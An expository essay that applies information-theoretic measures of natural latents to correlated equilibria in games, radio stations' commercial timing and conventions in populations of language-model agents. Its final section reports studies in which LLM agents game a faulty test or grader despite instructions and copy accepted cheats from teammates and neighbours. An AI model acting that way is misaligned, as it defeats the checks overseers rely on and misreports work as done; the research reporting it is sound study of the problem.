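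A driver told to go knows that the other is yielding, so going earns 7 and yielding would earn 6. A driver told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to be going or yielding. Yielding then earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and going would earn (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. So both follow the advice, and each earns an average of (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5, more than with either the light or independent choice.

The card mediates exactly because it fixes both actions, but its redundancy error is large. A driver who goes can infer the card. A driver yields two thirds of the time, and is then left with two equally likely cards, so the redundancy error is 2/3 × 1 = 0.667 bits for each driver. This is more than twice the mutual information between the actions. Each action has 0.918 bits of entropy and the pair has log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, so the actions share only 0.918 + 0.918 − 1.585 = 0.252 bits.

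Either driver can yield whether or not the other does. These possibilities link the drivers' four possible actions, two each, into one connected piece, so the Gács–Körner common part is a constant. A constant leaves the 0.252 bits unexplained, so there is no exact natural latent.

A fair coin is a simpler mediator than the card. The referee tosses it to select which driver may go, then tells that driver to go with probability 2/3 and to yield otherwise. The other driver always yields. Each driver goes alone with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and both yield with probability 1/3, so the actions have the same distribution as before. The coin mediates exactly because knowing its result makes one of the two actions certain.

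A driver who goes reveals how the coin fell. If a driver yields, the probability that the coin selected them is (1/2 × 1/3)/(2/3) = 1/4, which leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the coin. Each driver yields with probability 2/3, so the deterministic redundancy error is 2/3 × 0.811 = 0.541 bits. When both drivers yield, even someone who sees both can't tell how the coin fell, which leaves an average of 0.333 bits undetermined. Subtracting this average from the deterministic error gives a stochastic error of 0.208 bits.

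The full comparison, in bits, is:

| Latent | Mediation error | Deterministic redundancy errors, from X1 and from X2 | Stochastic redundancy errors, from X1 and from X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.252 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| A copy of X1 | 0 | 0 and 0.667 | 0 and 0.667 |
| The coin | 0 | 0.541 and 0.541 | 0.208 and 0.208 |
| The card | 0 | 0.667 and 0.667 | 0.667 and 0.667 |

The sum rule confirms the last two rows. When the mediation error is zero, the two stochastic redundancy errors must add up to the information that the latent carries about the actions, minus the 0.252 bits that the actions share with each other. The card carries 1.585 bits, so its errors total 1.333, or 0.667 each. The coin carries 1 − 0.333 = 0.667 bits, so its errors total 0.415, or 0.208 each after rounding.

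No exact mediator has a lower total stochastic error than the coin. Braun, Jain and colleagues (2015) give a formula, due to Hans Witsenhausen, in *Information-theoretic approximations of the nonnegative rank* for Wyner's quantity in any two-by-two table with one impossible outcome. For three equally likely outcomes, the formula gives 2/3 of a bit, which the coin attains. Bruno and Vaccaro (2026) prove in *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute* that computing Wyner's quantity for larger games is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method exists for all tables unless P = NP. Testing for an exact natural latent with the graph of possible pairs is still easy.

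The constant has the lowest total error in the table, in both forms. The referee's card causes all of the correlation, but an observer who wants a variable that both drivers reveal does better with the constant than with the card.

### Why the advice has to be private

The scheme works because the card has poor redundancy. If the referee showed both drivers the card, each would know when the other had been told to yield. On the card where both yield, either driver could then go and earn 7 instead of 6. The drivers average 5 only because a driver told to yield can't rule out that going would cause a crash.

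Any two-player correlated equilibrium whose actions have an exact natural latent L is a public lottery over Nash equilibria. By redundancy, each player's advice reveals L. By mediation, the advice carries no further information about what the other player will do once L is known. Each player therefore has the same beliefs about the other's action as anyone who knows only L, and the advice must be a best response to those beliefs. So for each value of L, the players are in a Nash equilibrium.

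The payoffs in such a lottery are averages of Nash payoffs. In Chicken, the two drivers' combined payoff is 9, 9 or 9.33 in the three Nash equilibria, so no such lottery can give them the combined 10 they get from the referee. The payoffs alone show that the referee's scheme has no exact natural latent.

Wang, Rane and Ishwar (2013), in *On Unconditionally Secure Multiparty Computation for Realizing Correlated Equilibria in Games*, asked when two players can replace a trusted referee by talking to each other, even if one of them might cheat and has unlimited computing power. If the players can speak simultaneously, they can replace the referee exactly when the mutual information between their actions equals Wyner's common information. This equality is also the condition for an exact natural latent.

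Two drivers can replace the traffic light by each picking heads or tails and announcing their choices at the same moment. If the choices match, the first driver goes, and otherwise the second does. Neither can bias the result, because if one driver picks at random with equal odds, the result is fair whatever the other picks. They can't replace the referee's cards this way, for which the two quantities are 0.252 and 0.667. If they have to speak in turn, they can't replace the light either, because at least one of them can always bias the result.

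Self-interested drivers need protection only against cheating that pays. Wang and colleagues also considered this weaker requirement. Earlier results by Aumann and Sergiu Hart imply that simultaneous talk can then achieve only averages of Nash payoffs, so the drivers still can't earn 5 each without a referee or some other source of private information.

Any mixture of overlapping news, experience and education can take the place of the referee's cards. Aumann proved in 1987 that if players start from the same probabilities and it is common knowledge that each maximises their expected payoff, their actions follow a correlated equilibrium. On this view, a light that everyone sees and a choice that nobody can predict are both special cases of correlated equilibrium, and exact natural latents should be rare among rational players.

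The theorem depends heavily on the shared starting probabilities. Aumann shows that without them, both players in a two-player zero-sum game can expect to gain. The players would also have no single joint distribution from which to calculate the errors, though an outside observer could still calculate them from their own.

### Watching for longer

Watching ten drivers instead of one almost eliminated the redundancy error on the road, but watching the same two drivers meet a hundred times at the junction doesn't help, because the referee draws a new card each time. Braun and colleagues prove that Wyner's quantity adds up over independent repetitions. Over a hundred meetings, the drivers' records share 25.2 bits, an exact mediator needs at least 66.7 bits, and the total stochastic redundancy error is at least 41.5 bits.

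Suppose two drivers either consult the referee at every meeting or choose independently at every meeting, and an observer thinks the two methods equally likely. With either method, each driver yields two thirds of the time, with no pattern from one meeting to the next. A record of one driver's actions, however long, therefore leaves the observer with the full bit of uncertainty about which method the drivers are using.

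The two records together soon settle the question. Drivers who choose independently both go in one meeting out of nine, so they have only a 0.3% chance of avoiding this for fifty meetings. With the referee it never happens. The method is thus a lasting convention that an observer can learn from the pair but not from either driver alone. Knowing the method doesn't secure mediation either, since if the drivers use the referee, their actions still share 0.252 bits at every meeting. In this case the convention fails both conditions. (A record that included the dents in one driver's car would reveal the method, but only because a dent is evidence about the other driver's action.)

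### More than two players

With three players, two can share a secret that the third doesn't know. In another of Aumann's examples, the first two players each choose between two actions. If their actions match and the third player makes a safe choice, all three get 2. The third player can instead bet on which of the two matching pairs the others will choose. A correct bet gives the third player 3 and the others nothing, while a wrong bet gives the third player nothing.

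If the first two players follow a fair coin that the third can't see, the third would earn an average of 1.5 by betting, so they play safe and everyone gets 2. No Nash equilibrium gives any player more than 1. The coin is an exact natural latent of 1 bit over the first two players. Over all three it still mediates, but redundancy fails by the full bit because the third player always does the same thing, whichever way the coin lands. The coin still satisfies the weaker form of redundancy, because any two of the three players include at least one whose action reveals it.

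In larger groups, most people interact with only a few others. Kakade, Kearns and colleagues (2003), in *Correlated Equilibria in Graphical Games*, study games on a network, in which a player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of their neighbours. A player and their neighbours form a neighbourhood. An arbitrary correlated equilibrium among n players with two actions each takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers to describe. Kakade and colleagues prove that each one has a simpler counterpart, which is also a correlated equilibrium and gives every player the same expected payoff. The counterpart has the same joint distribution of actions within each neighbourhood and, subject to that, the highest possible entropy, so it contains no correlation beyond what those distributions require.

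In the simpler equilibrium, nearby players screen a player off from everyone else. To find which ones are needed, one can add a link to the network between any two players who belong to the same neighbourhood. If removing a set of players from this new network separates two others, the actions of those two are independent given the actions of the set. The set that screens off a player therefore generally includes neighbours of neighbours as well as neighbours. In a row of four players, the middle two together screen off the ends from each other. The second player alone may not be enough, because that player's payoff can depend on the combination of what the first and third do.

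This is mediation, but each part of the network has a different set of actions as its mediator, and distant players need not reveal it. Suppose each driver in a long row chooses one action to use against both neighbours and adds up the two payoffs. A referee goes down the row giving private advice. With probability 1/3, the referee tells the first driver to go, and otherwise to yield. If a driver is told to go, the referee tells the next one to yield. If a driver is told to yield, the referee tosses a fair coin to decide what to tell the next one. Any two adjacent drivers then have the same three equally likely outcomes as before, so everyone follows the advice.

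In this row, the actions of the drivers on either side of any one driver are independent given that driver's action, because the payoffs add up. The actions of adjacent drivers share 0.252 bits of information, those of drivers two places apart share 0.044, and those of drivers three places apart share 0.012. Ten places apart, they share less than a millionth of a bit. A variable that each of two drivers' actions reveals can't have more entropy than the information those actions share, so a variable that every driver in a long row reveals must have almost no entropy.

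A public light could instead tell every second driver to go. This is also an equilibrium of the same game on the same row, and each driver's action still screens off the drivers on one side from those on the other. But each action now also reveals the light's signal, which is an exact natural latent of 1 bit however long the row is. So when neighbours screen a driver off from the rest of the row, the whole group may or may not have a natural latent.

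The theorem also guarantees only that the simpler equilibrium exists, and players may be in a different one. Suppose one light controls two junctions, and the drivers at one never meet the drivers at the other. The light is a natural latent over all four drivers. The simpler equilibrium has the same payoffs but gives each junction its own independent light, so no informative variable can be read off each of the four drivers. Ortiz, Schapire and Kakade (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Correlated Equilibria*, give two procedures that converge to the correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy, and interpret them as ways that players could learn. Players who learned this way would not end up with traffic lights, because a light gives each junction only 1 bit of entropy, while independent random choice, which is also an equilibrium, gives 1.84 bits.

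## Radio stations choosing when to play commercials: testing for a hidden equilibrium in data

Economists who study real markets rarely know which equilibrium the firms are in. They have records of what the firms did, and often the only sign of a hidden equilibrium is that the firms' actions are correlated. Some econometric tests use this correlation as evidence and rely on the mediation condition under another name.

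The best-studied case is radio. Many listeners change stations when commercials start. If every music station in a town plays its commercials at the same time, listeners can't avoid them by switching, so more people hear them. This benefits advertisers, but it is less clear whether it benefits stations. Ratings measure a station's average audience, not the audience for its commercials, and a listener who finds commercials on every station may put on a CD instead. If enough listeners do that, stations are better off playing their commercials at different times.

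Sweeting (2009), in *The strategic timing incentives of commercial radio stations*, estimated which incentive is stronger. He used logs of what American music stations broadcast on 59 days in 2001, roughly the first five days of each month. If stations everywhere played commercials at five minutes to the hour, they might want to match each other, or each might find that time convenient. But if stations in one town cluster at five minutes to the hour and stations in a very similar town cluster at ten minutes to, convenience is a poor explanation. A wish to match explains both towns, because it can make either time an equilibrium. Multiple equilibria usually make a game harder to estimate, but here they help to reveal what the stations want.

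Sweeting found that stations want to play commercials at the same time, especially in smaller markets and during drivetime, when people commute. Their coordination is far from perfect, partly because presenters have to fit commercials around songs of different lengths.

### How the test works

Sweeting's main estimates assume that each station cares equally about all the others and that stations in a market behave alike in equilibrium. De Paula and Tang (2012), in *Inference of Signs of Interaction Effects in Simultaneous Games With Incomplete Information*, developed a test that needs neither assumption. Each player either acts or doesn't. For a radio station, acting means playing a commercial at :55. Player i's gain from acting is

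uᵢ + sᵢ × (number of other players who act) − eᵢ

Here uᵢ is the basic benefit of acting, sᵢ is what player i gains or loses for each other player who acts, and eᵢ is a cost only player i knows. The analyst compares games with the same observed conditions, such as the hour of the day. The crucial assumption is that the players' private costs are independent given those conditions.

In equilibrium, each player acts if the expected gain is positive. If Fᵢ(c) is the probability that player i's private cost is below c, then player i acts with probability

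pᵢ = Fᵢ(uᵢ + sᵢ Σ pⱼ)

where the sum is over the other players. Several sets of probabilities may solve these equations, and each solution is an equilibrium.

Within one equilibrium, only the players' private costs vary from game to game. Each player's costs are independent of the others', so their actions are independent too. If all the games in the data come from one equilibrium, no player's action is correlated with the number of others who act. De Paula and Tang prove that if the games come from more than one equilibrium, at least one player's action is correlated with that number.

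The sign of the correlation reveals the incentive. Rearranging the equilibrium equation gives

Σ pⱼ = (Fᵢ⁻¹(pᵢ) − uᵢ)/sᵢ

If sᵢ is positive, the right side rises with pᵢ, so player i acts more often in exactly those equilibria where the others do, and the correlation is positive. The correlation is negative if sᵢ is negative.

So the test checks whether a constant mediates between the players' actions. If it doesn't, the hidden equilibrium is an exact mediator, but this conclusion relies on the assumption of independent costs, not on the data. With two players, no data could contradict it, because a copy of one player's action always mediates. With larger groups, the analyst can check whether a mediator with two values fits the data. Five players with two actions each have a joint distribution with 31 free probabilities, but a mediator with two values has only 11 unknowns (two probabilities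 for each player, and the weight on one of the values), so most distributions don't fit one.

### What the radio data show

De Paula and Tang (2011), the working-paper version of the article, reports results for the three most popular stations in each market, using Sweeting's data. A game is one market in one hour of one day, and there are about 6,500 games for each of four hours. The test rejects a single equilibrium at the 5% level if its statistic exceeds 7.81. The statistic is 13.51 for 4–5 pm and 21.35 for 5–6 pm, the two drivetime hours, but 3.86 for noon–1 pm and 4.23 for 9–10 pm. In both drivetime hours the correlation is positive for all three stations, so they appear to want to play commercials at the same time.

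The statistic also varies with market size. In the smallest third of markets, it is 19.06 for 4–5 pm and 26.07 for 5–6 pm, compared with 4.94 and 3.22 in the largest third. De Paula and Tang suggest that larger markets have more stations outside the top three for listeners to turn to, which weakens the incentive to match.

The results for noon and the evening don't show that stations are indifferent to each other then, because a weak incentive may not produce a second equilibrium. For example, if two identical players have private costs that follow a standard normal distribution, and u = −s/2, the only equilibrium when s is below about 2.51 is for each to act half the time. At s = 2.53 there is also an equilibrium in which each acts with probability 0.4 and another in which each acts with probability 0.6. At s = 3.20 these probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9.

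Private costs might also not be independent. A long news bulletin could delay commercials on every station in a town, and private advice of the kind the referee gave at the junction would correlate actions within a single equilibrium. De Paula and Tang therefore repeated the test, matching the top station on one day with the second station on the day before and the third station two days before. Events that affect only one day can't produce a correlation between stations matched this way, but an equilibrium that lasts all year can. The statistic was still significant in both drivetime hours, at 27.27 and 10.13, and still insignificant in the other two hours.

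### How much one action reveals

The test can come out positive even when redundancy is very poor. Suppose two players have two equally likely equilibria. In one equilibrium each player acts with probability 0.9, and in the other with probability 0.1. Both players act with probability (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, and each acts half the time overall, so the covariance between their actions is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. These are the same probabilities as in the road example where drivers take the wrong side 10% of the time, so one action again leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the equilibrium.

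With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the covariance is only (0.36 + 0.16)/2 − 0.25 = 0.01, and observing one action leaves 0.971 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the equilibrium. The equilibrium mediates exactly in both cases.

A large enough sample can reveal even the weaker equilibrium. A covariance of 0.01 corresponds to a correlation of 0.04. With 6,536 independent games, as in the 5–6 pm radio data, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.012 if the true correlation is zero. An analyst would therefore usually detect a hidden equilibrium, but would have almost no idea which equilibrium any particular game came from.

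Watching each player for longer helps if the group stays in the same equilibrium and private costs are independent from day to day. Calculating the redundancy error in bits:

| Observations of one player | Acts with probability 0.9 or 0.1 | Acts with probability 0.6 or 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 | 0.971 |
| 3 | 0.138 | 0.916 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.753 |
| 59 | practically 0 | 0.218 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.083 |

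With one observation of each player, the equilibrium isn't even a good approximate natural latent. In the 0.9 and 0.1 case, its total error in the deterministic form is 0.938 bits, while a constant leaves only 0.320 bits of correlation unexplained. With ten observations of each player, the equilibrium's total error falls to about 0.005 bits and the constant's rises to 0.995 bits. In the other case, 59 observations, the number of days in the radio logs, still leave more than 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the equilibrium.

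Observing some players for longer never helps identify the equilibrium. De Paula and Tang give an example with three players who each prefer to act when the others don't. In one equilibrium, they act with probabilities 0.061, 0.776 and 0.011. In another, the second and third players swap probabilities, but the first player's stays the same because the expected number of others who act is unchanged. If the two equilibria are equally likely, observing one choice by the second or third player leaves 0.460 bits of uncertainty about the equilibrium, while observing any number of the first player's choices leaves the full bit. With long records, the weaker form of redundancy can still hold, as it did for the coin that the third player couldn't see.

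### Why two players are too few

Detecting that there are several equilibria is easier than finding out what they are. In the 0.9 and 0.1 example, both players act with probability 0.41, neither acts with probability 0.41, and each acts alone with probability 0.09. These probabilities would be the same if the first player always acted in one equilibrium and never in the other, while the second acted with probability 0.82 and 0.18 respectively. The first player's action would then determine the equilibrium, and the second's would leave 0.680 bits of uncertainty about it. In the original example, each player's action leaves 0.469 bits. So with two players and one action from each, the data don't even determine the redundancy errors.

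A third player usually settles the matter. Suppose one equilibrium has weight w, and let dᵢ be the difference between player i's probabilities of acting in the two equilibria. The covariance between players 1 and 2 is w(1 − w)d₁d₂, and the other pairs follow the same pattern. Therefore

cov(X1, X2) × cov(X1, X3) / cov(X2, X3) = w(1 − w)d₁²

The average product of all three players' deviations from their means is w(1 − w)(1 − 2w)d₁d₂d₃, which supplies the missing information about w. This product, the covariances and each player's average together determine both equilibria, apart from which one to call the first. The method fails if any player behaves the same way in both equilibria, because that player's covariances with the others are then zero.

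*Identification of games of incomplete information with multiple equilibria and unobserved heterogeneity* (Aguirregabiria and Mira, 2019) applies general results about mixtures to this problem. Three players with two actions each are generally enough to recover two hidden states. Five players are enough to recover four hidden states if each has two actions, or nine if each has three. With two players, recovery is impossible however many actions they have, but the table of their joint actions still gives a minimum for the number of hidden states.

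Three days of data can replace three players if the equilibrium stays the same and the private costs are drawn anew each day. For games whose conditions change over time, *Identification of Dynamic Games with Unobserved Heterogeneity and Multiple Equilibria* (Luo, Xiao and Xiao) uses four periods of data to recover the probability of each action in each hidden state. *Identification and estimation of incomplete information games with multiple equilibria* (Xiao, 2018) gives conditions for recovering the payoffs too, without assuming that all the data come from one equilibrium. Xiao applied this method to when radio stations play commercials and again found evidence of more than one equilibrium.

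### Markets that differ in unrecorded ways

The main objection is that the hidden variable may not be an equilibrium. Commuters in one town may get home earlier than those in another, which would make :50 the better time for every station there. If the analyst has no data on commuting, the stations' choices will be correlated across towns even if each town has only one equilibrium. Re-pairing the days doesn't help, because the difference between the towns lasts all year.

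An example from Aguirregabiria and Mira makes it possible to compare the two explanations. Students in a class choose high or low effort, and each gains more from high effort if classmates also choose it. The payoffs depend as well on an index of the teacher's skill and effort, between 0 and 1. When the index is 0.52 there are three equilibria, in which students choose high effort with probability 0.05, 0.52 or 0.94. Below about 0.48 only a high-effort equilibrium exists, and above about 0.61 only a low-effort one. (Students in this example tend to work less when the teacher does more.)

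Suppose an analyst who can't observe the teachers studies a mixture of classes, half with a teacher index of 0.45 and half with 0.65. With the published parameters, over 90% of students work hard in the first kind of class and under 1% in the second. Students' efforts are strongly correlated across the mixture, even though each class has only one possible equilibrium. The teacher index mediates exactly between the students, and it can be inferred from the efforts of a large enough group of them. The equilibrium satisfies both conditions equally well, because in these classes it is a relabelling of the teacher index.

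Mediation and redundancy therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change behaviour. If students at 0.52 are in the low-effort equilibrium, convincing them all that their classmates will work hard could move them to the high-effort one, whereas at 0.65 they would drift back to low effort.

Aguirregabiria and Mira's reply uses extra information about payoffs. They first recover the hidden states from the players' joint actions, without deciding whether each state is an equilibrium or a kind of market. They then use an observed variable for each player that affects only that player's payoffs, such as a firm's local labour costs. A change in a rival's costs changes the rival's behaviour without directly changing the firm's own payoffs. With enough such changes, they can work out from the firm's responses how its payoffs depend on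 what its rivals do. Two hidden states are different equilibria of one game if their payoffs are the same, and different kinds of market if not.

This works only if the analyst can match hidden states across different values of the observed variables, because the first step recovers the states without labelling them. In a numerical example with three players, one player's true payoffs from acting are 6, 2, 2 and −1, depending on what the other two do. If the analyst swaps the two hidden states for half the values of the observed variables, the estimates become −15.1, 11.1, 8.1 and −4.1. The analyst can avoid such errors by assuming, for instance, that the same state is always the most common, or that the hidden difference between markets adds the same amount to a player's payoff whatever the others do, but the conditions for a correct match are not fully testable.

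The method also assumes that each piece of information is either known to all the players or private to one of them. If two stations have the same owner and share information that a third lacks, their actions will be correlated even when the equilibrium and the kind of market are fixed. The states the method recovers may then be neither equilibria nor kinds of market.

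## Naming conventions in populations of language models

Researchers can repeat an experiment on a population of language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can clear every agent's memory, keep the payoffs the same, and count how often the population settles on each convention. An economist can't restart a town in this way to see whether its radio stations would settle on a different time for commercials.

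*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) has LLM agents play the naming game. In the main version, 24 agents share a pool of ten letters. At each step, two randomly drawn agents each pick a letter. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. The prompt shows each agent its own last five interactions and its score over them. It describes a game with a single partner and doesn't mention the larger group, and agents earn no points for agreement across the group.

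All the agents in a population ran on the same model: Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 (from Meta) or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (from Anthropic). Populations of every model came to agree on one letter. Three of the models reached agreement by about the fifteenth round of pairings, and Llama 2 took longer. Llama 3 populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations choosing from all 26 letters.

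### Two halves of one population

We can split the 24 agents into two halves of 12. X1 and X2 are the names that agents in the first and second halves pick next, and L is the name the population eventually settles on. The calculations are simplest with two names, Q and M, a case that Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested.

Before the first interaction, every memory is empty and the agents choose independently. The two halves of the population therefore share 0 bits of information, so a constant is an exact natural latent and the name that eventually wins is a poor one. Suppose that agents have no initial preference and that whichever name more of them pick first goes on to win, with a coin toss to settle ties. (Real populations are less predictable than this.) A half splits six against six with probability 924/4,096 = 0.226, and that split leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the winner. A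 split of seven against five leaves 0.869 bits. Averaged over all possible splits, the redundancy error is 0.731 bits for each half.

Mediation also fails, because conditioning on the winner creates a correlation of 0.300 bits between two otherwise independent halves. Once an observer knows that M won, a first half that favoured Q implies a second half that favoured M. The 24 first choices split evenly with probability 0.161, so the two halves together leave 0.161 bits of uncertainty about the winner. Each stochastic redundancy error is therefore 0.731 − 0.161 = 0.570. As the sum rule requires, the two errors add up, within rounding, to 1.139, which is the 0.839 bits that the winner carries about the choices plus the mediation error of 0.300.

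The name comes much closer to being a natural latent once the agents have agreed on it. If each agent independently uses a different name 1% of the time, the choices of 12 agents leave only about a billionth of a bit of uncertainty about the agreed name. If every agent always uses the agreed name, it is an exact natural latent, as the side of the road was.

Stray choices may not be independent, however, because agents remember them. Early in a game, a Llama 3.1 agent that has matched on M once and then played M against a partner's Q switches to Q 84% of the time. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes agents that hear an unfamiliar word and immediately replace all their old words with it, a related departure from the classical naming game. One agent's stray choice can therefore cause another in the other half, and the agreed name doesn't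 explain that correlation. In practice, stray choices may be rare. When Flint Ashery and colleagues started populations from full agreement, three of the four models kept the agreed name, whichever name it was.

How one divides the population into halves can matter more. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) puts 16 agents on fixed networks in which each agent plays with only three others, and its full title lists fragmentation among the outcomes. Suppose such a network splits into two regions, and each settles on Q or M independently with equal odds. If each half is one region, the halves share no information. If each half contains agents from both regions, the names used in both regions can be read from either half, and the pair of names is an exact natural latent of 2 bits.

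### When every run ends with the same name

For most of the models, the winning name carries much less than the 1 bit one might expect from payoffs that treat Q and M identically. The table gives the results of 40 runs per model, the entropy implied by their frequencies, and the number of committed agents (agents that always use the rival name) needed to overturn an established convention.

| Model | Runs won by M and by Q | Entropy of the name, in bits | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
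|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 and 14 | 0.934 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 36 and 4 | 0.469 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 | 40 and 0 | 0 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 and 0 | 0 | 10 of 24 | none |

In the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 populations, an observer who knows the model can predict the name before the game starts. The name satisfies both conditions, but only trivially, as a constant does. M won 40 times out of 40, but that doesn't prove Q can never win. If Q won 7% of the time, M would still win 40 in a row about one time in twenty, and the name would carry about 0.37 bits.

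Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias to how agents respond to mixed experience, not to their first choices, which were close to even for all four models. A Llama 3.1 agent that has played M against Q and then Q against M picks M next 85% of the time. With the letters exchanged, it picks Q only 45% of the time. By the third interaction, M's overall share has risen from 51% to 56%, and agents then pick M more often because they meet it more often. They call this a collective bias because testing single agents with empty memories wouldn't reveal it.

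The same bias affects how easily a minority can change the convention. In earlier experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25% of the group. Among the models it ranged from 2% to 67%, and Llama 3.1 populations that started on Q switched to M without any committed agents. A committed agent is also a small exception to redundancy, because its choices don't depend on the convention. The convention can still be inferred from a half of the population that contains mostly ordinary agents.

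The convention a group settles on is more predictable in larger groups. In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible five-interaction memory. They then simulated populations far too large to run directly. For GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 0.626 to 0.720, 0.981 and then 1.00 across four increasing group sizes. The entropy of the convention therefore fell from 0.95 bits to 0.86, 0.14 and then nearly zero.

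In a small group, the first few pairings can determine by chance which word wins, but in a large group chance averages out and the bias determines the winner. The group size at which only one outcome remains ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The losing word is often still a stable convention, meaning that a group already using it would keep using it, but large groups that start with empty memories never settle on it.

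Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, argue that a pattern is a norm only if similar groups can settle on different behaviour. If interaction drives every group to the same result, they call it "social scaffolding" instead. By this test, a small group's naming convention can be a norm even when a large group's, with the same agents and payoffs, is not. The entropy of the name across similar groups gives a graded version of the test.

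### One model, many copies

All the agents in these populations are copies of one model, so they share its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Shared weights could make the agents agree even if no convention had formed between them.

In Flint and colleagues' results, populations of Qwen and Phi agents given the words "her" and "his" settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 agents settled on "his". As an extreme case, suppose each model's choice is certain, and an observer watches two populations that have never interacted. The observer knows only that both run on the same model, with all four models equally likely. The observer can infer either population's word from the other's, so the word is an exact natural latent of 1 bit over the two populations. The model's identity also mediates between them, but it has 2 bits of entropy, and either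 word determines only 1 of them. The model's identity determines the word, as the uniqueness theorem requires.

Mediation and redundancy therefore can't distinguish a convention from a shared cause in the weights. Re-pairing can distinguish them by combining the first half of the agents from one run with the second half from another, much as De Paula and Tang re-paired days in their radio data. For an observer who knows that the agents run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, halves of the same run share up to 0.934 bits about Q and M, while halves of separate runs share none because each run starts afresh. The correlation within a run must come from that run's history. In the "her" and "his" example, the full bit remains after re-pairing, so it comes from the weights.

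Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise a different worry about what the models share. The models' training data probably includes research on coordination games, so agents may be reproducing a known result. When they showed the prompt to 14 models, most recognised a coordination game and identified repeating a successful move as the best choice. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

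In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that every model they asked responded that it was playing against one partner. If agents kept their first successful name, different pairs would settle on different names and the group would never agree. Committed minorities would also fail to change the group's convention if agents were following a script that ended with a fixed name.

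The two sides are partly explaining different things. Knowledge from training may well explain why agents agree at all, but it can't explain why Claude populations chose M in 26 runs and Q in 14, since the weights were the same every time. For Llama 3, the weights determine which name the population adopts, but only through interaction, because the agents' first choices were split almost evenly.

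In other models, conventions depend more on shared preferences. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, repeated the naming game with twelve open models, again with 24 agents and ten names. Ten of the models formed conventions in most runs, usually much faster than the classical naming game predicts. Bin Tareaf attributes this to the agents preferring the same names, with little negotiation. He had shown every agent the names in the same order. When he gave each agent its own random order, seven of the eight models he retested still reached agreement in every run, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. A population that mixes agents from several models would be a better test, which Flint Ashery and colleagues leave for future work.

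### Cheating that spreads from neighbour to neighbour

Identical agents can also behave differently because they have seen different things. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The experiments used 20,111 agents from six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and allowed them to report the problem instead.

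Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' previous submissions, labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some of that gap may reflect problems that tempt every agent, but Vaid also planted records to isolate the effect. For the main model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, adding one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96%. (The baseline was high partly because agents knew that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted.)

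A team's record works somewhat like a traffic light that every driver can see. Teammates work on private copies of the task, so once an observer knows the record and the problem, little else correlates their next submissions. The observer can also infer a good deal about the record from each submission. If the observer considers the record equally likely to contain an accepted cheat or only honest work, the 94% and 4% rates imply a redundancy error of 0.285 bits.

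Vaid's networks had no common record. Each of 256 agents saw the latest unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. When the honest agents posted no warnings, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

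Cheating is then a local practice, but an observer can't detect it from every agent. Suppose the observer thinks an agent is equally likely to have a cheating neighbour or not. An agent that cheats has one with probability 0.22/0.23 = 0.96. But 56% of agents with a cheating neighbour stay honest, so an honest agent still has a cheating neighbour with probability 0.28/0.77 = 0.36. On average, 0.79 of the observer's original 1 bit of uncertainty remains after seeing one submission, nearly three times as much as in the teams.

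Looking at more agents helps only if they are close together. A cheat can spread by at most one link per round, so distant agents may have seen only honest code while cheating is common elsewhere. No single variable describes what all 256 agents have seen. The cheating is also not a convention in the game-theoretic sense, since Vaid's agents gained nothing by matching their neighbours.

Cheating can spread much further through a shared channel. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematics problems. After the group had solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and the exploit spread through a shared library. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. But DeepMind describes a cohort of agents adopting the exploit after early reluctance, so one agent's behavior might not have revealed what the library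 contained.

How much an observer can learn from an agent's conduct also depends on the agent's model. Claude Opus 5.5 agents reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat, so an observer could learn nothing about the record from their submissions. Conduct can also stop being informative when the task changes. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, including those in networks where cheating had spread on the first.

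## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the set of possible equilibria

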